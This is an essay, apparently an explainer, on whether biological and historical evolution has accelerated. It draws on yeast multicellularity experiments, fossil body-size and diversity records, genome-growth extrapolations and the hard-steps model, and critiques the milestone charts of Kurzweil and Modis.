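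Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity* reported that the 2012 result did not greatly surprise the biologist Richard Grosberg, who had argued that multicellularity should be fairly easy to evolve. A more serious doubt is that the daily settling test may not resemble anything in nature. Ratcliff and colleagues chose it because it was convenient, not because it was common. But other pressures can also favour clusters. In an earlier experiment that Ratcliff's team cites, single-celled algae evolved into eight-celled clusters when kept with a small-mouthed predator.

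Clusters may even spread without any benefit from size. *Constraints on the G1/S transition pathway may favor selection of multicellularity as a passenger phenotype* (2026) describes a competition between snowflakes and single cells that differed only in *ACE2*. Both carried a mutation in *CLN3*, a gene that helps control when cells divide. The snowflakes outcompeted the single cells over more than 100 generations of growth and dilution, with no settling step.

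Staying together does not remove every conflict. Single-celled *K. lactis* can persist among the snowflakes as free-riders. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* (2026) attributes this coexistence to physical interactions between the single cells and the snowflakes.

### From clusters to visible bodies

Large clusters took longer to evolve. In 2018 a team at Georgia Tech began an experiment that it intends to run for decades. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the first 600 days, or about 3,000 generations. The team deleted *ACE2* at the start so that the cells would already form clusters, and then selected for fast settling in 15 populations. Five could not use oxygen, five relied on it, and five could both use oxygen and ferment sugar.

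All five populations that did not use oxygen became visible to the naked eye. Their average radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume. A typical cluster went from about 100 cells to 450,000. The cells became longer, which reduced crowding, and their branches became so entangled that a cluster held together even after individual links broke. The material began weaker than gelatin and ended as tough as wood. The populations that used oxygen grew only about sixfold and stayed microscopic.

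In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025) followed ten of these populations to 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. Yeast with a doubled genome had taken over in all ten within the first 50 days, because doubling made the cells larger and longer. Under the same daily selection, the populations that could both respire and ferment stopped getting larger after about 200 days, while those without oxygen kept growing.

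The experiment has since passed 1,500 days and 7,500 generations, according to Bozdag. Its clusters are large but still have nothing like an animal's tissues. Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues found that genetically identical yeast can switch at random between two forms, which hints at how differences between cells might begin (*Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection in experimentally evolved multicellular yeast*, 2025). Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron say biologists still know little about how development, the control of what each cell does and where, evolves from nothing.

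### Why a little oxygen kept yeast small

It is surprising that the oxygen-using yeast failed to grow large, because many scientists think rising oxygen made large animals possible. To examine this directly, Bozdag and colleagues (2021) kept 20 snowflake yeast populations under daily selection for size for 145 days, or about 812 generations. Yeast that could not use oxygen grew 93% larger on average, and yeast that depended on oxygen grew 97% larger when it had plenty. At about a quarter of today's atmospheric oxygen level, the oxygen-dependent yeast grew by only 9%, which was not statistically significant. A control group that could also ferment grew by 37%.

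A simple model in the same paper explains why. Oxygen soaks into a round cluster to a depth $\theta$, so in a cluster of radius $r$ the fraction of cells without oxygen is

$$p = \left(1 - \frac{\theta}{r}\right)^3.$$

The model assumes that cells with oxygen grow 6.8 times as fast as those without. Suppose oxygen reaches 10 micrometres into the cluster. At a radius of 20 micrometres, an eighth of the cells lack oxygen, and the cluster's average growth rate is 6.1 times that of a cell without oxygen. At a radius of 100 micrometres, 73% lack oxygen and the average falls to 2.6 times, less than half the rate at 20 micrometres.

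Without oxygen, all the cells grow at the slow rate whatever the cluster's size, so large clusters don't have this disadvantage. It also disappears when oxygen reaches the centre. Large clusters lose to small ones only at intermediate oxygen levels. Bozdag and colleagues tested this by engineering large and small snowflakes and making them compete. The large ones won without oxygen and with plenty of it, but lost at the intermediate level.

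*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) shows that large clusters can overcome the limit on supply by stirring the liquid around them. As their cells use up nutrients, the liquid's density changes, creating a current that brings in more food. Individual clusters can then grow exponentially to visible size without evolving any transport system. This exponential growth occurs within one cluster's lifetime and is not evidence about the pace of evolution.

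### Where did the billion years go?

The laboratory times are best read as a lower limit, because the researchers applied the same strong selection every day, while a natural population might go for long periods without any advantage in forming clusters. Even if clustering took a million times longer in nature than the 60 days of the first yeast experiment, it would need only about 164,000 years, less than 0.02% of the gap between *Qingshania* and the Cambrian animals. Fossils also show that eukaryotes had already taken this step when the gap began.

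The delay must therefore have come later. Low oxygen may have held back large bodies for much of the period. The yeast results make this more plausible, though a yeast cluster is a crude model of the ancestors of animals. Development may also have evolved slowly regardless of oxygen. These explanations have different implications for a general law of acceleration. If oxygen was the obstacle, the timing depended partly on the planet's chemistry, whereas if development was the obstacle, the next stage took hundreds of millions of years even though an earlier stage had supplied useful tools.

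Multicellular life eventually created a feedback that might have sped up evolution. Ratcliff, Conlin and Herron describe how plants made room for herbivores and pollinators, which made room for predators and parasites, with each new kind of organism creating ways of life for others. Determining whether later evolution became faster as a result requires measurements of how quickly organisms changed, not just the dates when they first appeared.

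## Has biological evolution speeded up?

Whether evolution has speeded up depends on the measure. The maximum size of organisms increased mainly in two steps. Raw counts of fossil groups rise at an increasing percentage rate, but much of that acceleration disappears when palaeontologists correct for uneven sampling. Genome sizes fit a steady exponential, but only for selected organisms. The innovations that writers on the origin of intelligent life most often suggest were improbable came at roughly even intervals.

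### Body size

*Two-Phase Increase In The Maximum Size Of Life Over 3.5 Billion Years* (Payne, Boyer and colleagues, 2009) lists the largest known fossil organism from each geological period. The maximum volume rose by about 16 orders of magnitude, a factor of ten thousand trillion. *Dates of pronounced jump (~6 orders of magnitude) in maximum size*, a BioNumbers database entry on the paper, lists two jumps of about six orders of magnitude each, one about 1.9 billion years ago and the other between 600 and 450 million years ago.

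Sixteen orders of magnitude is about 53 doublings, since $16/\log_{10}2 \approx 53$. Over 3.5 billion years, that averages one doubling every 66 million years, though growth rarely matched that average.

| Part of the record | Growth, in orders of magnitude | Implied doubling time, in millions of years |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 16 | 66 |
| Second jump, 600 to 450 million years ago | 6 | 7.5 |
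| Since the second jump, all life | 3 | 45 |
| Since the second jump, animals only | 1.5 | 90 |
| Before the second jump, leaving out the first | about 1 | roughly 900 |

The figures since the second jump come from a University of Waikato blog post that compares the largest Ordovician animal, a relative of squid, with today's blue whale and giant sequoia. The last row is 16 minus everything else, so rounding could change it a lot. Even so, the doubling time clearly didn't shrink steadily. It was very long for most of the record, fell to a few million years, and then lengthened again.

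The volume of the largest organisms has grown faster over time in absolute terms. It has risen a thousandfold since the Ordovician, so nearly all of the increase came in the last eighth of life's history. However, the percentage growth rate peaked around the Cambrian.

A later estimate changes the totals but not the pattern. In *Hierarchical complexity and the size limits of life*, Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase at about 18 orders of magnitude over 3.8 billion years, and linked much of it to the origin of eukaryotes and the spread of multicellular life. Both innovations changed how organisms are built, which fits a stepwise record because a new kind of construction can raise the size limit quickly and then reach its own limits.

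According to *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*, the variety of plant forms also rose in bursts, as new reproductive and vegetative structures let plants move into harsher environments. As with animal bodies, many of these structures appeared long after the genes involved in making them.

### Diversity

The best case for acceleration comes from the number of kinds of organism. In *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend*, Markov and Korotayev (2007) studied the number of marine genera (groups of closely related species) over the roughly 540 million years since the start of the Cambrian. A hyperbola fitted the data much better than an exponential or a logistic curve.

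Korotayev, Markov and Grinin report in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* that the hyperbola accounts for 85% of the variation in marine genera and the exponential for 46%. When they add land organisms, the figures are 95% and 67%. For land organisms alone, the figures are much closer, at 94% and 86%.

For the number of genera to grow hyperbolically, each genus must contribute more to growth as the total rises. Korotayev and colleagues suggest this might happen because diverse communities are more stable, so each genus lasts longer, and because new species create openings for others. Growth was faster in the Mesozoic, the age of dinosaurs, than before, mainly because fewer genera died out. It was faster still in the Cenozoic, the last 66 million years, mainly because more genera appeared.

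The mechanism is plausible, but the fit depends heavily on the steep rise near the present, where sampling can distort the data most. A count of fossil genera depends on how many fossils palaeontologists have collected and where. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, used data representing 3.5 million specimens and found the steep late rise only when they used older methods of counting. When they standardised the samples, they found a modest rise in diversity and no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous. Diversity in the Neogene, which began about 23 million years ago, was less than twice its level in the middle of the Palaeozoic, more than 350 million years earlier.

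Phillipi, Czekanski-Moir and Ivany (2024), in *Global Phanerozoic biodiversity*, tested how much of the change in fossil diversity over time could come from sampling alone. They resampled a database of modern sea life 48 times, once for each slice of about 11 million years in the fossil record, using only places whose number and spread matched the fossil sites of that slice. True diversity was the same every time, yet the resulting curve explained 41% of the variation in raw fossil counts and 25% of the variation in standardised ones.

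The constant model underestimated Cenozoic diversity, so there was probably some real increase. A single step up at the start of the Cenozoic fitted the standardised counts better than a continuous rise did.

The sampling problem makes the number of land vertebrate species appear to grow exponentially. Close, Benson and colleagues (2020), in *The apparent exponential radiation of Phanerozoic land vertebrates is an artefact*, found that the area covered by known fossil sites grows exponentially towards the present. During the Cenozoic it grew fourfold, while the area of land grew by about 15%. When they compared regions of equal size, the number of species stayed roughly flat for more than 180 million years, rose two- to threefold after the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous, and did not rise again. The size of that increase is uncertain because mammal teeth preserve well and are easy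 to identify, which inflates mammal counts. The study also left out flying animals.

A regional count can miss growth in the global total if regions become more different from one another. Close and colleagues accept this, and think the fossil record is too patchy to give a global total for land vertebrates. Their paper *The spatial structure of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* reports a similar result for the sea. Sustained long-term growth explained little of the variation among regions, and the extent of reefs explained much more.

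Other researchers still think that the late rise is real. *Why the Early Paleozoic was intrinsically prone to marine extinction* treats it as robust even after corrections for sampling. Cermeño, García-Comas and colleagues (2022), in *Post-extinction recovery of the Phanerozoic oceans and biodiversity hotspots*, reproduced it with a model in which marine life diversifies region by region on moving continents. In the model, growth is logistic, but less than 2% of the shallow seas ever get more than halfway to their maximum diversity, so growth in most regions is still nearly exponential.

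In this model, mass extinctions repeatedly interrupt the growth. When Cermeño and colleagues removed the Late Devonian extinction, diversity later in the Palaeozoic came out two to three times higher. The long interval between the end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous extinctions, which gave life time to diversify, explains much of the late rise. The net growth rate depends on temperature and food and has a fixed upper limit of 3.5% per million years, at which diversity doubles about every 20 million years. The rate doesn't rise as the number of genera grows. Even on this view, marine diversity grows exponentially with setbacks, so the hyperbola isn't needed to explain it.

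### Genomes

Genome size comes closer to what Kurzweil means by "order", because functional DNA stores instructions that help an organism survive. Total DNA is a poor guide, since much of it consists of copies and of stretches with no known function. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, therefore estimated only the functional, non-repeated part. He plotted it for the first prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria), the first eukaryotes, worms, fish and mammals. The best-fitting line was

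$$\log_{10} y = 8.64 + 0.89x,$$

where $y$ is the number of DNA base pairs, or letters, and $x$ is time in billions of years, counted as negative in the past. Functional genomes grew 7.8-fold per billion years on this estimate, doubling about every 340 million years.

Sharov attributes genome growth to genes helping other genes. A gene that improves the copying of DNA makes every other gene more reliable, and a larger genome has more genes that can duplicate and take on new functions. If genomes grew at the same rate before the first known cells, they would have started from a single base pair about 10 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov concluded that life may have arrived from another star system, and repeated the argument in a later paper with Gordon.

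The first objection is to Sharov's choice of genomes. Nobody has DNA from the first cells, so he used the smallest known genomes of living microbes instead. These belong to parasites, which may have lost genes because they rely on their hosts for many functions. He chose them because a smaller starting genome makes the line steeper and the estimated origin of life more recent. He also left out plants, partly because their genomes contain a lot of duplicated DNA and partly because those genomes grew more slowly and he wanted the "best performing" groups. Thale cress, a flowering plant, has about a third as much functional DNA as a mammal, although flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time by his dates. The largest known bacterial genome implies growth of only 2.5-fold per billion years.

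The straight line also averages out large changes in speed. In Sharov's own figures, growth per billion years was about threefold between the first prokaryotes and the first eukaryotes, and more than twentyfold between eukaryotes and worms. With only five points, two of them guesses, a good fit is weak evidence that growth was steady. Sharov accepts that the fit is consistent with exponential growth but doesn't prove it.

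The extrapolation is weaker still. *Earth before life*, a reply to both papers, points out that there are hardly any data for the first two billion years of Earth's history and that genomes could have grown at a very different rate then. If life began on Earth, they must have grown faster at first. Suppose genomes went from one base pair to half a million between 4.5 and 3.5 billion years ago. That takes 19 doublings, or one every 53 million years, which is six times as fast as Sharov's rate for the later period, so growth would have slowed down. Starting from a longer first molecule would reduce the difference, but a single exponential can cover the whole history of life only if life is older than the Earth.

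Juckett (2026), in *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends*, extended the method to seven measures, including gene number and the energy needed to build a cell, and got an average starting date of 8.6 billion years ago. He first tested the method on computers, where tracing the number of transistors on a chip back to one gives about 1949, close to the invention of the transistor. That result is no reason to expect the method to work for cells. Juckett has to make the disputed assumption that chemistry before life and evolution after it add complexity at the same rate. He describes the analysis as speculative.

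### A rising maximum without a drive

Even if maximum genome size or bodily complexity did grow exponentially, that wouldn't show that evolution favours complexity. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that random change is enough to raise the maximum. *The Cosmic Zoo* (Bains and Schulze-Makuch, 2016) explains why. Life probably began near the minimum complexity that a working cell needs, and a lineage at that minimum can become more complex but not simpler. Over time, the most complex lineage is likely to move further from the minimum, even if every lineage above the minimum is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it.

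A simple model of this is a random walk in which a lineage moves one step up or down at random in each period and turns back whenever it reaches the minimum. After $n$ steps, its average distance from the minimum is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, or 8 units after 100 steps and 16 after 400. Doubling the average distance takes four times as long, so progress slows.

The record-holder is ahead of the average because it is the luckiest of many lineages. Its lead grows roughly with the square root of time if the number of lineages stays fixed, and in direct proportion to time if that number grows exponentially. If each step changes size by a fixed factor, the lead is measured in doublings. In the second case, the record-holder's size therefore grows exponentially even though no lineage tends to get larger. A chart of the largest body or the "best performing" genome therefore can't show on its own that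 evolution has a direction.

A general drive towards complexity should have made the simplest organisms more complex too, but they have remained simple. Bains and Schulze-Makuch estimate that bacteria and archaea, which are cells without a nucleus, still make up about half of all life by mass. This supports Gould's view of life as a whole, but selection may still have pushed particular lineages towards complexity, for example through an arms race between predators and prey.

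Gould's argument places a limit on one side only, but there may be others. In *Mapping life’s disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026) represented 944 specimens, ranging from bacteria to trees, as silhouettes and branching skeletons. They measured how densely and evenly these shapes and 15,389 artificial ones filled space. Living forms occupied only 0.04% of the range the artificial shapes covered. They clustered around threads, rounded bodies and dense branching structures, and almost never combined a compact mass with long, sparse appendages.

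Dera and colleagues attribute the empty space to physics, metabolism and development. If they are right, evolution doesn't move freely away from the minimum and may be unable to produce some kinds of complexity. The percentage is only a rough figure, because it depends on which artificial shapes the researchers drew and on flattening every organism into two dimensions. The study also doesn't measure how fast complexity evolved, since all the specimens are modern. It makes unlimited random spread less likely, but it isn't evidence that evolution is driven toward complexity.

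### Hard steps

Another approach is to ask how long the rarest innovations should take. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) explain in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* that he found this odd because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the lifetime of a star. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, the Earth should be younger than it is. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, and that we live on one of the rare planets where it happened in time.

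He traced the delay to a few hard steps, innovations whose expected waiting time is long compared with the time a planet stays habitable. Let $T$ be that habitable time. Suppose $n$ steps must happen in order, and that step $i$ has a constant small chance $\lambda_i$ of happening in each year once the step before it is complete. The probability density for the steps to happen at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$, with $t_0 = 0$, is

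$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i(t_i - t_{i-1})} \approx \lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n.$$

The exponential factors are close to 1 because every $\lambda_iT$ is much smaller than 1. The right-hand side doesn't contain the dates, so on a planet where all the steps succeed, every ordered set of dates is equally likely. It is as if someone had picked $n$ dates at random between 0 and $T$ and then sorted them. The dates divide $T$ into $n+1$ gaps with the same average length, so the expected date of step $k$ is

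$$\frac{kT}{n+1}.$$

On planets that succeed, the average time a hard step takes does not depend on how hard it is. A step a thousand times less likely than another makes success much rarer, but it takes no longer on average when success does occur. The model therefore predicts no acceleration, because the last gap should be about as long as the first. If each stage made the next one easier, as Kurzweil's law requires, and the steps became easy enough that they no longer counted as hard, the later gaps should shrink.

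Carter argued for no more than one or two hard steps, because with more, the last should fall nearer the end of the Sun's life. Later estimates suggest that a brightening Sun or a shortage of carbon dioxide will end most life, or at least land plants, in 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. That puts humans 70% to 80% of the way through the available time. With $n$ hard steps, the last should come $n/(n+1)$ of the way through, so this timing suggests two to four hard steps.

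The most popular candidates in the literature that Mills and colleagues surveyed number five. Taking $T$ as 5.5 billion years, from 4.5 billion years ago to one billion years from now, gives these expected dates:

| Candidate step | Expected date, in billions of years ago | Approximate date from evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.6 | by 3.5, perhaps by 3.8 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 | before 2.4, perhaps before 3.0 |
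| Eukaryotic cells | 1.8 | about 1.9 |
| Animal multicellularity | 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| *Homo sapiens* | about now | less than 0.001 |

The match is good but doesn't prove much. Each expected date has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 billion years, so the model would also fit many other sequences. The people who drew up the list also knew the dates, and some of them leave out animal multicellularity because multicellular life in general has evolved many times. The table does show that the major innovations can look evenly spaced, without the shrinking intervals that Kurzweil describes.

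### Did the environment set the pace?

Mills and colleagues doubt that any of these steps was hard. They propose that the early Earth was unsuitable for some of them, and that each became likely once conditions allowed. On this view, humans arrived late because the planet took billions of years to become habitable for them. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they undermine one of its main assumptions, that only improbability could have delayed humans.

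Bains and Schulze-Makuch have to explain why some innovations seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have made the same change and died out. The first success can also remove the opportunity for a second, which they call "pulling up the ladder". For example, once the ancestor of plants had taken in a photosynthetic cell, it had no role for another to fill.

Oxygen is the leading candidate for an environmental limit. Payne and colleagues found that both jumps in body size came with or slightly after a rise in atmospheric oxygen. They inferred that life already had the potential for larger bodies and realised it soon after the limit lifted. But in the yeast experiments of Bozdag and colleagues, a little oxygen limited size more than no oxygen did, contrary to physiological models, which had assumed that more oxygen always allows larger bodies. A first, small rise in oxygen might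 therefore have delayed the evolution of large organisms.

New dates for the rises in atmospheric oxygen match the jumps in body size less closely than earlier dates did. Wang and Li (2026), in *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, used oxygen isotopes in ancient sulphate, which record the atmosphere more directly than most marine evidence. They place the main rises at 2.4 to 2.1 billion, 1.3 to 1.0 billion, and 440 to 410 million years ago. The first jump in size came about 200 million years after the first rise ended. The second jump began about 400 million years after the second rise ended, and was over before the third rise started.

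The timing of the second jump better matches the rise of oxygen in the ocean, where the organisms in question lived. Wang and Li think the ocean gained oxygen much later than the air did, because dissolved iron, sulphur compounds and organic matter kept using it up. One of the ocean's main phases of oxygenation ran from about 800 to 500 million years ago, which overlaps the jump. Oxygen looks more like a condition for large bodies than a trigger that quickly produced them.

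*Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* attributes the timing of the most important innovations to the difficulty of each transition and the need for suitable ancestors, not to the environment. On this account, land plants appeared more than 100 million years after most animal groups simply because moving onto land was difficult. This explanation is compatible with long delays but not with Carter's mathematics, which assumes that only the previous step changes the odds of the next one.

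Better fossils and dates could help decide between these accounts. If the environment determined the pace, innovations should appear soon after conditions become suitable, and in several lineages at about the same time. If the steps were hard, long delays should be common even in good conditions, and repeats should be rare. An extinct lineage that had independently evolved a supposedly unique trait would be strong evidence against a hard step. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence for a hard step, because soft-bodied organisms seldom fossilise and the first lineage to evolve the trait may have prevented others from doing so.

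## Do charts of historical milestones show real acceleration?

The candidate hard steps came at roughly even intervals, but on Kurzweil's milestone charts the intervals shrink from billions of years to decades. One reason is that the charts continue through human history. They also contain many more events, which their compilers had to choose.

### How the charts are built

The "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots each event's age on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. In one list, agriculture began 11,000 years ago and the wheel and writing appeared about 6,100 years later, so agriculture is plotted at 11,000 across and 6,100 up. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

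Someone compiling a single list could pick events to fit the line, so Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists together. They came from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and they followed the same trend. He also plotted a merged list of "canonical milestones".

The canonical milestones in these charts are Modis's, but his claim in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the data for all the charts came from two of his articles is too broad. *Countdown to Singularity*, Kurzweil's source notes, cites research papers on early life for the first chart. Modis also warns that the lists behind the milestones are less independent than they look. He added the dates to a list from the biochemist Paul Boyer, one list was his own, and another had been posted online by a biology professor for a class. Kurzweil then counted the average of thirteen of the lists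 as a fifteenth source.

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, prints the thirteen original lists, which contain 302 dates. The lists differ widely, with dates for *Homo sapiens* ranging from 100,000 to 1.7 million years ago. Some cover only human ancestry (one starts 60 million years ago, another 4.4 million), so merging them with general histories adds events to the recent past. Of the twelve lists by other people, only Sagan's reaches the twentieth century, and Modis wrote his own partly to fill that gap.

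To merge the lists, Modis sorted the dates into time buckets of equal width on a logarithmic scale, so that older buckets cover longer periods. He chose the buckets so that each would contain one cluster of dates, and each cluster became a canonical milestone. This method favours milestones that are evenly spaced on that scale.

Modis also used the list to measure complexity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, with importance $I$, then the complexity added by milestone $i$ is

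$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i},$$

where $\Delta T_i$ is the gap that follows it. Complexity then rises steeply simply because the gaps shrink, so it provides no independent evidence of acceleration. The list also counts the first orangutan for as much as the origin of life.

### A hyperbola, not an exponential

If the rate of events grew exponentially, the gaps between them would take the same number of years to halve each time. In Modis's list, the billion-year gap after the first eukaryotes is followed by one of 570 million years, so the gaps took about a billion years to nearly halve. The 125-year gap after the Industrial Revolution is followed by one of 50 years, so the gaps more than halved in 125 years. Halving now takes far less time than it did, so the growth is faster than exponential.

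Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, identified the curve. Following the physicist Alexander Panov, he replaced each gap with its inverse, which gives a rate in events per year. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, the best fit was

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029 - t},$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity in 2029. It has a simple interpretation: the gap after any event is about half the time remaining until 2029. Two thousand years before that date, milestones are about a thousand years apart, and two hundred years before it they are about a century apart.

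Korotayev then fitted a list that Panov had compiled separately, with 20 events from the origin of life to the information revolution. The result was almost the same:

$$y = \frac{1.886}{2027 - t}.$$

Both fits had an $R^2$, the share of variation that a curve accounts for, of about 0.999. Korotayev had doubted such lists and had many complaints about their events and dates. The agreement changed his mind, because Modis and Panov had worked without knowing of each other and used no common sources. Panov's sources were mostly in Russian and Modis's were all in English. The two dates are also close to the one in a well-known formula for world population that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960.

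Korotayev is right that Kurzweil's charts do not show an exponential. They may not show a hyperbolic process in history either, because the way people choose events can produce the same curve.

### Why even spacing is enough

Suppose someone lists the same number of events for every tenfold span of time before the present: a few between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago, a few between 1 billion and 100 million, and so on. Each event is then more recent than the one before by the same factor, $f$. If an event happened $T$ years ago, the next happened $T/f$ years ago, and the gap between them is

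$$\Delta T = T - \frac{T}{f} = T\left(1 - \frac{1}{f}\right).$$

The gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age. Taking logarithms gives $\log \Delta T = \log T + \log(1 - 1/f)$, which is a straight line with a slope of 1 on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The rate of events is

$$\frac{1}{\Delta T} = \frac{1}{1 - 1/f}\times\frac{1}{T},$$

which is a hyperbola that becomes infinite at $T = 0$, the present.

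Modis's canonical list has 27 dated events, from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago. If the ages fell by the same factor $f$ at each step, the 26 steps would cover a factor of 2 billion, so $f$ would be $(2\times10^9)^{1/26}$, or about 2.3. The gap after each event would be 56% of that event's age, and the rate would be $1.78/T$. The table compares this imaginary list with the real one.

| Event number | Age if evenly spaced, in years | Gap if evenly spaced | Modis's event and its age | Gap in Modis's list |
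|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 billion | 5.6 billion | Milky Way, 10 billion | 6 billion |
| 7 | 71 million | 40 million | Flowering plants, 139 million | 84 million |
| 14 | 224,000 | 126,000 | Use of fire, 325,000 | 125,000 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 900 | Wheel and writing, 4,907 | 2,470 |
| 26 | 11 | 6 | DNA, transistor and nuclear energy, 50 | 45 |

The real list is close to even in this sense, with two to four events in every tenfold span from 10 billion years ago to 10 years ago. The uneven spacing of Modis's actual dates raises the typical constant in the formula from 1.78 to about 1.9, which is close to both of Korotayev's values.

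A history with no acceleration could produce the same chart. If an equally important event had happened every five years for 10 billion years, there would be two billion events at a constant rate. But if someone kept only three from each tenfold span of time before the present, such as 1,000 to 10,000 years ago, the points would still form a straight line with a singularity at the present. People have good reasons to make lists like this. Old evidence disappears, and a history that gave each period space in proportion to its length would leave out the last 10,000 years entirely.

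The acceleration could still be real, since a complete and unbiased list would look the same if equally important events had become more frequent in proportion to $1/T$. But the chart supports acceleration only if its events are equally important, and neither Modis nor Kurzweil has an independent way to check that.

Sagan's list shows how strongly the format can affect the spacing of milestones. On his one-year calendar, a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. From the first worms to the early evolution of the primate brain, his entries come every 38 to 50 million years. From the first dynasties of Egypt to the present, they come every 400 or 500 years. Sagan was filling in one day or one second at a time, so his entries show no acceleration within either period. Modis considered this a defect of the calendar, but his own logarithmic buckets also impose a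 spacing.

The near-perfect fits are less impressive than they look. The rates in Modis's list cover more than eight orders of magnitude, so a point can be wrong by 50% and still lie very close to the line. Even 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic axis would typically give an $R^2$ of about 0.97.

The agreement between Modis and Panov has a similar explanation. Their sources were independent, but both chose a few dozen turning points to cover billions of years, and both looked back from about 2000. Even spacing would lead both lists to a singularity near that date. The fitted dates are somewhat later, largely because of the last few gaps. A singularity in 2000 would require a last gap of about 28 years, but Modis's is 45, and moving the singularity later brings that point closer to the line. Panov's own calculation, using a different method, gave 2004.

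The pattern also depends on where a list begins. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes cosmic evolution as slowing down for the first few billion years after the Big Bang. The canonical list begins with the Milky Way, so it leaves that period out.

### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), Kevin Drum objected to the first chart. He agreed with Kurzweil that machines would reach human intelligence, but noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book appeared. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Any line on which the gap between events is roughly half their age has this result, since an event two weeks ago must be followed by another event one week later.

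Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that anyone drawing the chart in 1800 would have found the singularity happening then, as would anyone drawing it when cities first appeared or when radio was invented. In his view, the singularity is an illusion people see whenever they look back at exponential growth.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He said a trend can be extended only if time is on a linear axis, and only after checking that nothing will stop the growth. He added that the milestone charts were meant only to show that there had been acceleration. He also compared his Singularity to the edge of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see.

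Kurzweil is right that a logarithmic scale of time before the present can't extend into the future, since it never reaches even the present. But his remedy, a linear time axis, doesn't support an exponential forecast, because extending Korotayev's hyperbola on that axis leads to a singularity in 2029. If the charts show only past acceleration, as Kurzweil says, they also can't support his claim that order and complexity have grown exponentially.

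Kelly was wrong to call the curve exponential, and he overstated his case in saying that any graph with two logarithmic axes has a singularity at the present, since events at steady intervals would give a horizontal line. His claim that an observer in 1800 would have found the singularity at that date depends on which events the observer listed. With Korotayev's formula and the same standard of importance, the gaps between events would have shrunk to about 110 years by then, and the singularity would still have been more than two centuries away. To find it in 1800, the observer would have needed extra events from the preceding decades that later writers left out or merged.

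That is quite likely, because Modis's list does merge events in this way. One milestone combines the steam engine with the American and French revolutions, and another combines electricity, radio, cars and aeroplanes. People who lived through these changes might well have listed them separately. Kelly's argument is therefore a good one about how people make lists, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of the curve.

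Kurzweil's weaker claim, that change has accelerated, is still plausible for human history. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, but farming, writing and industry all belong to the last 12,000 years or so. Selective memory could fully explain this pattern only if archaeologists had missed comparable changes by earlier people. They could easily have missed new customs or languages, but not fields, cities and factories. This evidence comes from archaeology, and the charts add little to it.

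### How secure are the oldest points?

The biological part of the canonical list depends on a few uncertain dates. It places eukaryotes at 2.0 billion years ago, the first multicellular life at 1.0 billion and the Cambrian event at 0.43 billion, so the gaps shrink from 1.0 to 0.57 billion years, as the argument for acceleration requires. But if multicellular life dates to 1.63 billion years ago, the age of the *Qingshania* fossils from North China, the gaps grow from 0.37 to 1.20 billion years, which is deceleration.

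The date for the Cambrian event is questionable too. The Cambrian began about 540 million years ago, but Modis's date is later because he combined the Cambrian event with the first land plants, trees and reptiles. Using the earlier date would shorten the second gap to 1.09 billion years, still about three times the first.

Modis describes the billion-year milestone as "sponges, seaweeds", but the probable red algae from India are about 1.6 billion years old. A defender could keep the date by saying that the milestone means more advanced multicellular life, though this would change the definition after fossils were found that did not fit the pattern.

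Panov's list has a similar weakness. It places life at 4.0 billion years ago, an oxygen crisis at 1.5 billion and the Cambrian explosion at about 0.55 billion, which leaves gaps of 2.5 and 0.95 billion years. Wang and Li's oxygen dates put the first main rise between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. If the middle of that range, 2.25 billion, is used instead, the gaps are nearly equal, at 1.75 and 1.70 billion years.

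Neither correction would noticeably worsen Korotayev's fits. With *Qingshania* in the Modis–Kurzweil list, the $R^2$ would still be above 0.99, even though the gaps between milestones around the origin of multicellular life would be getting longer. Because such a reversal barely affects the fit, a high $R^2$ is very weak evidence that any particular stage of evolution was faster than the last.

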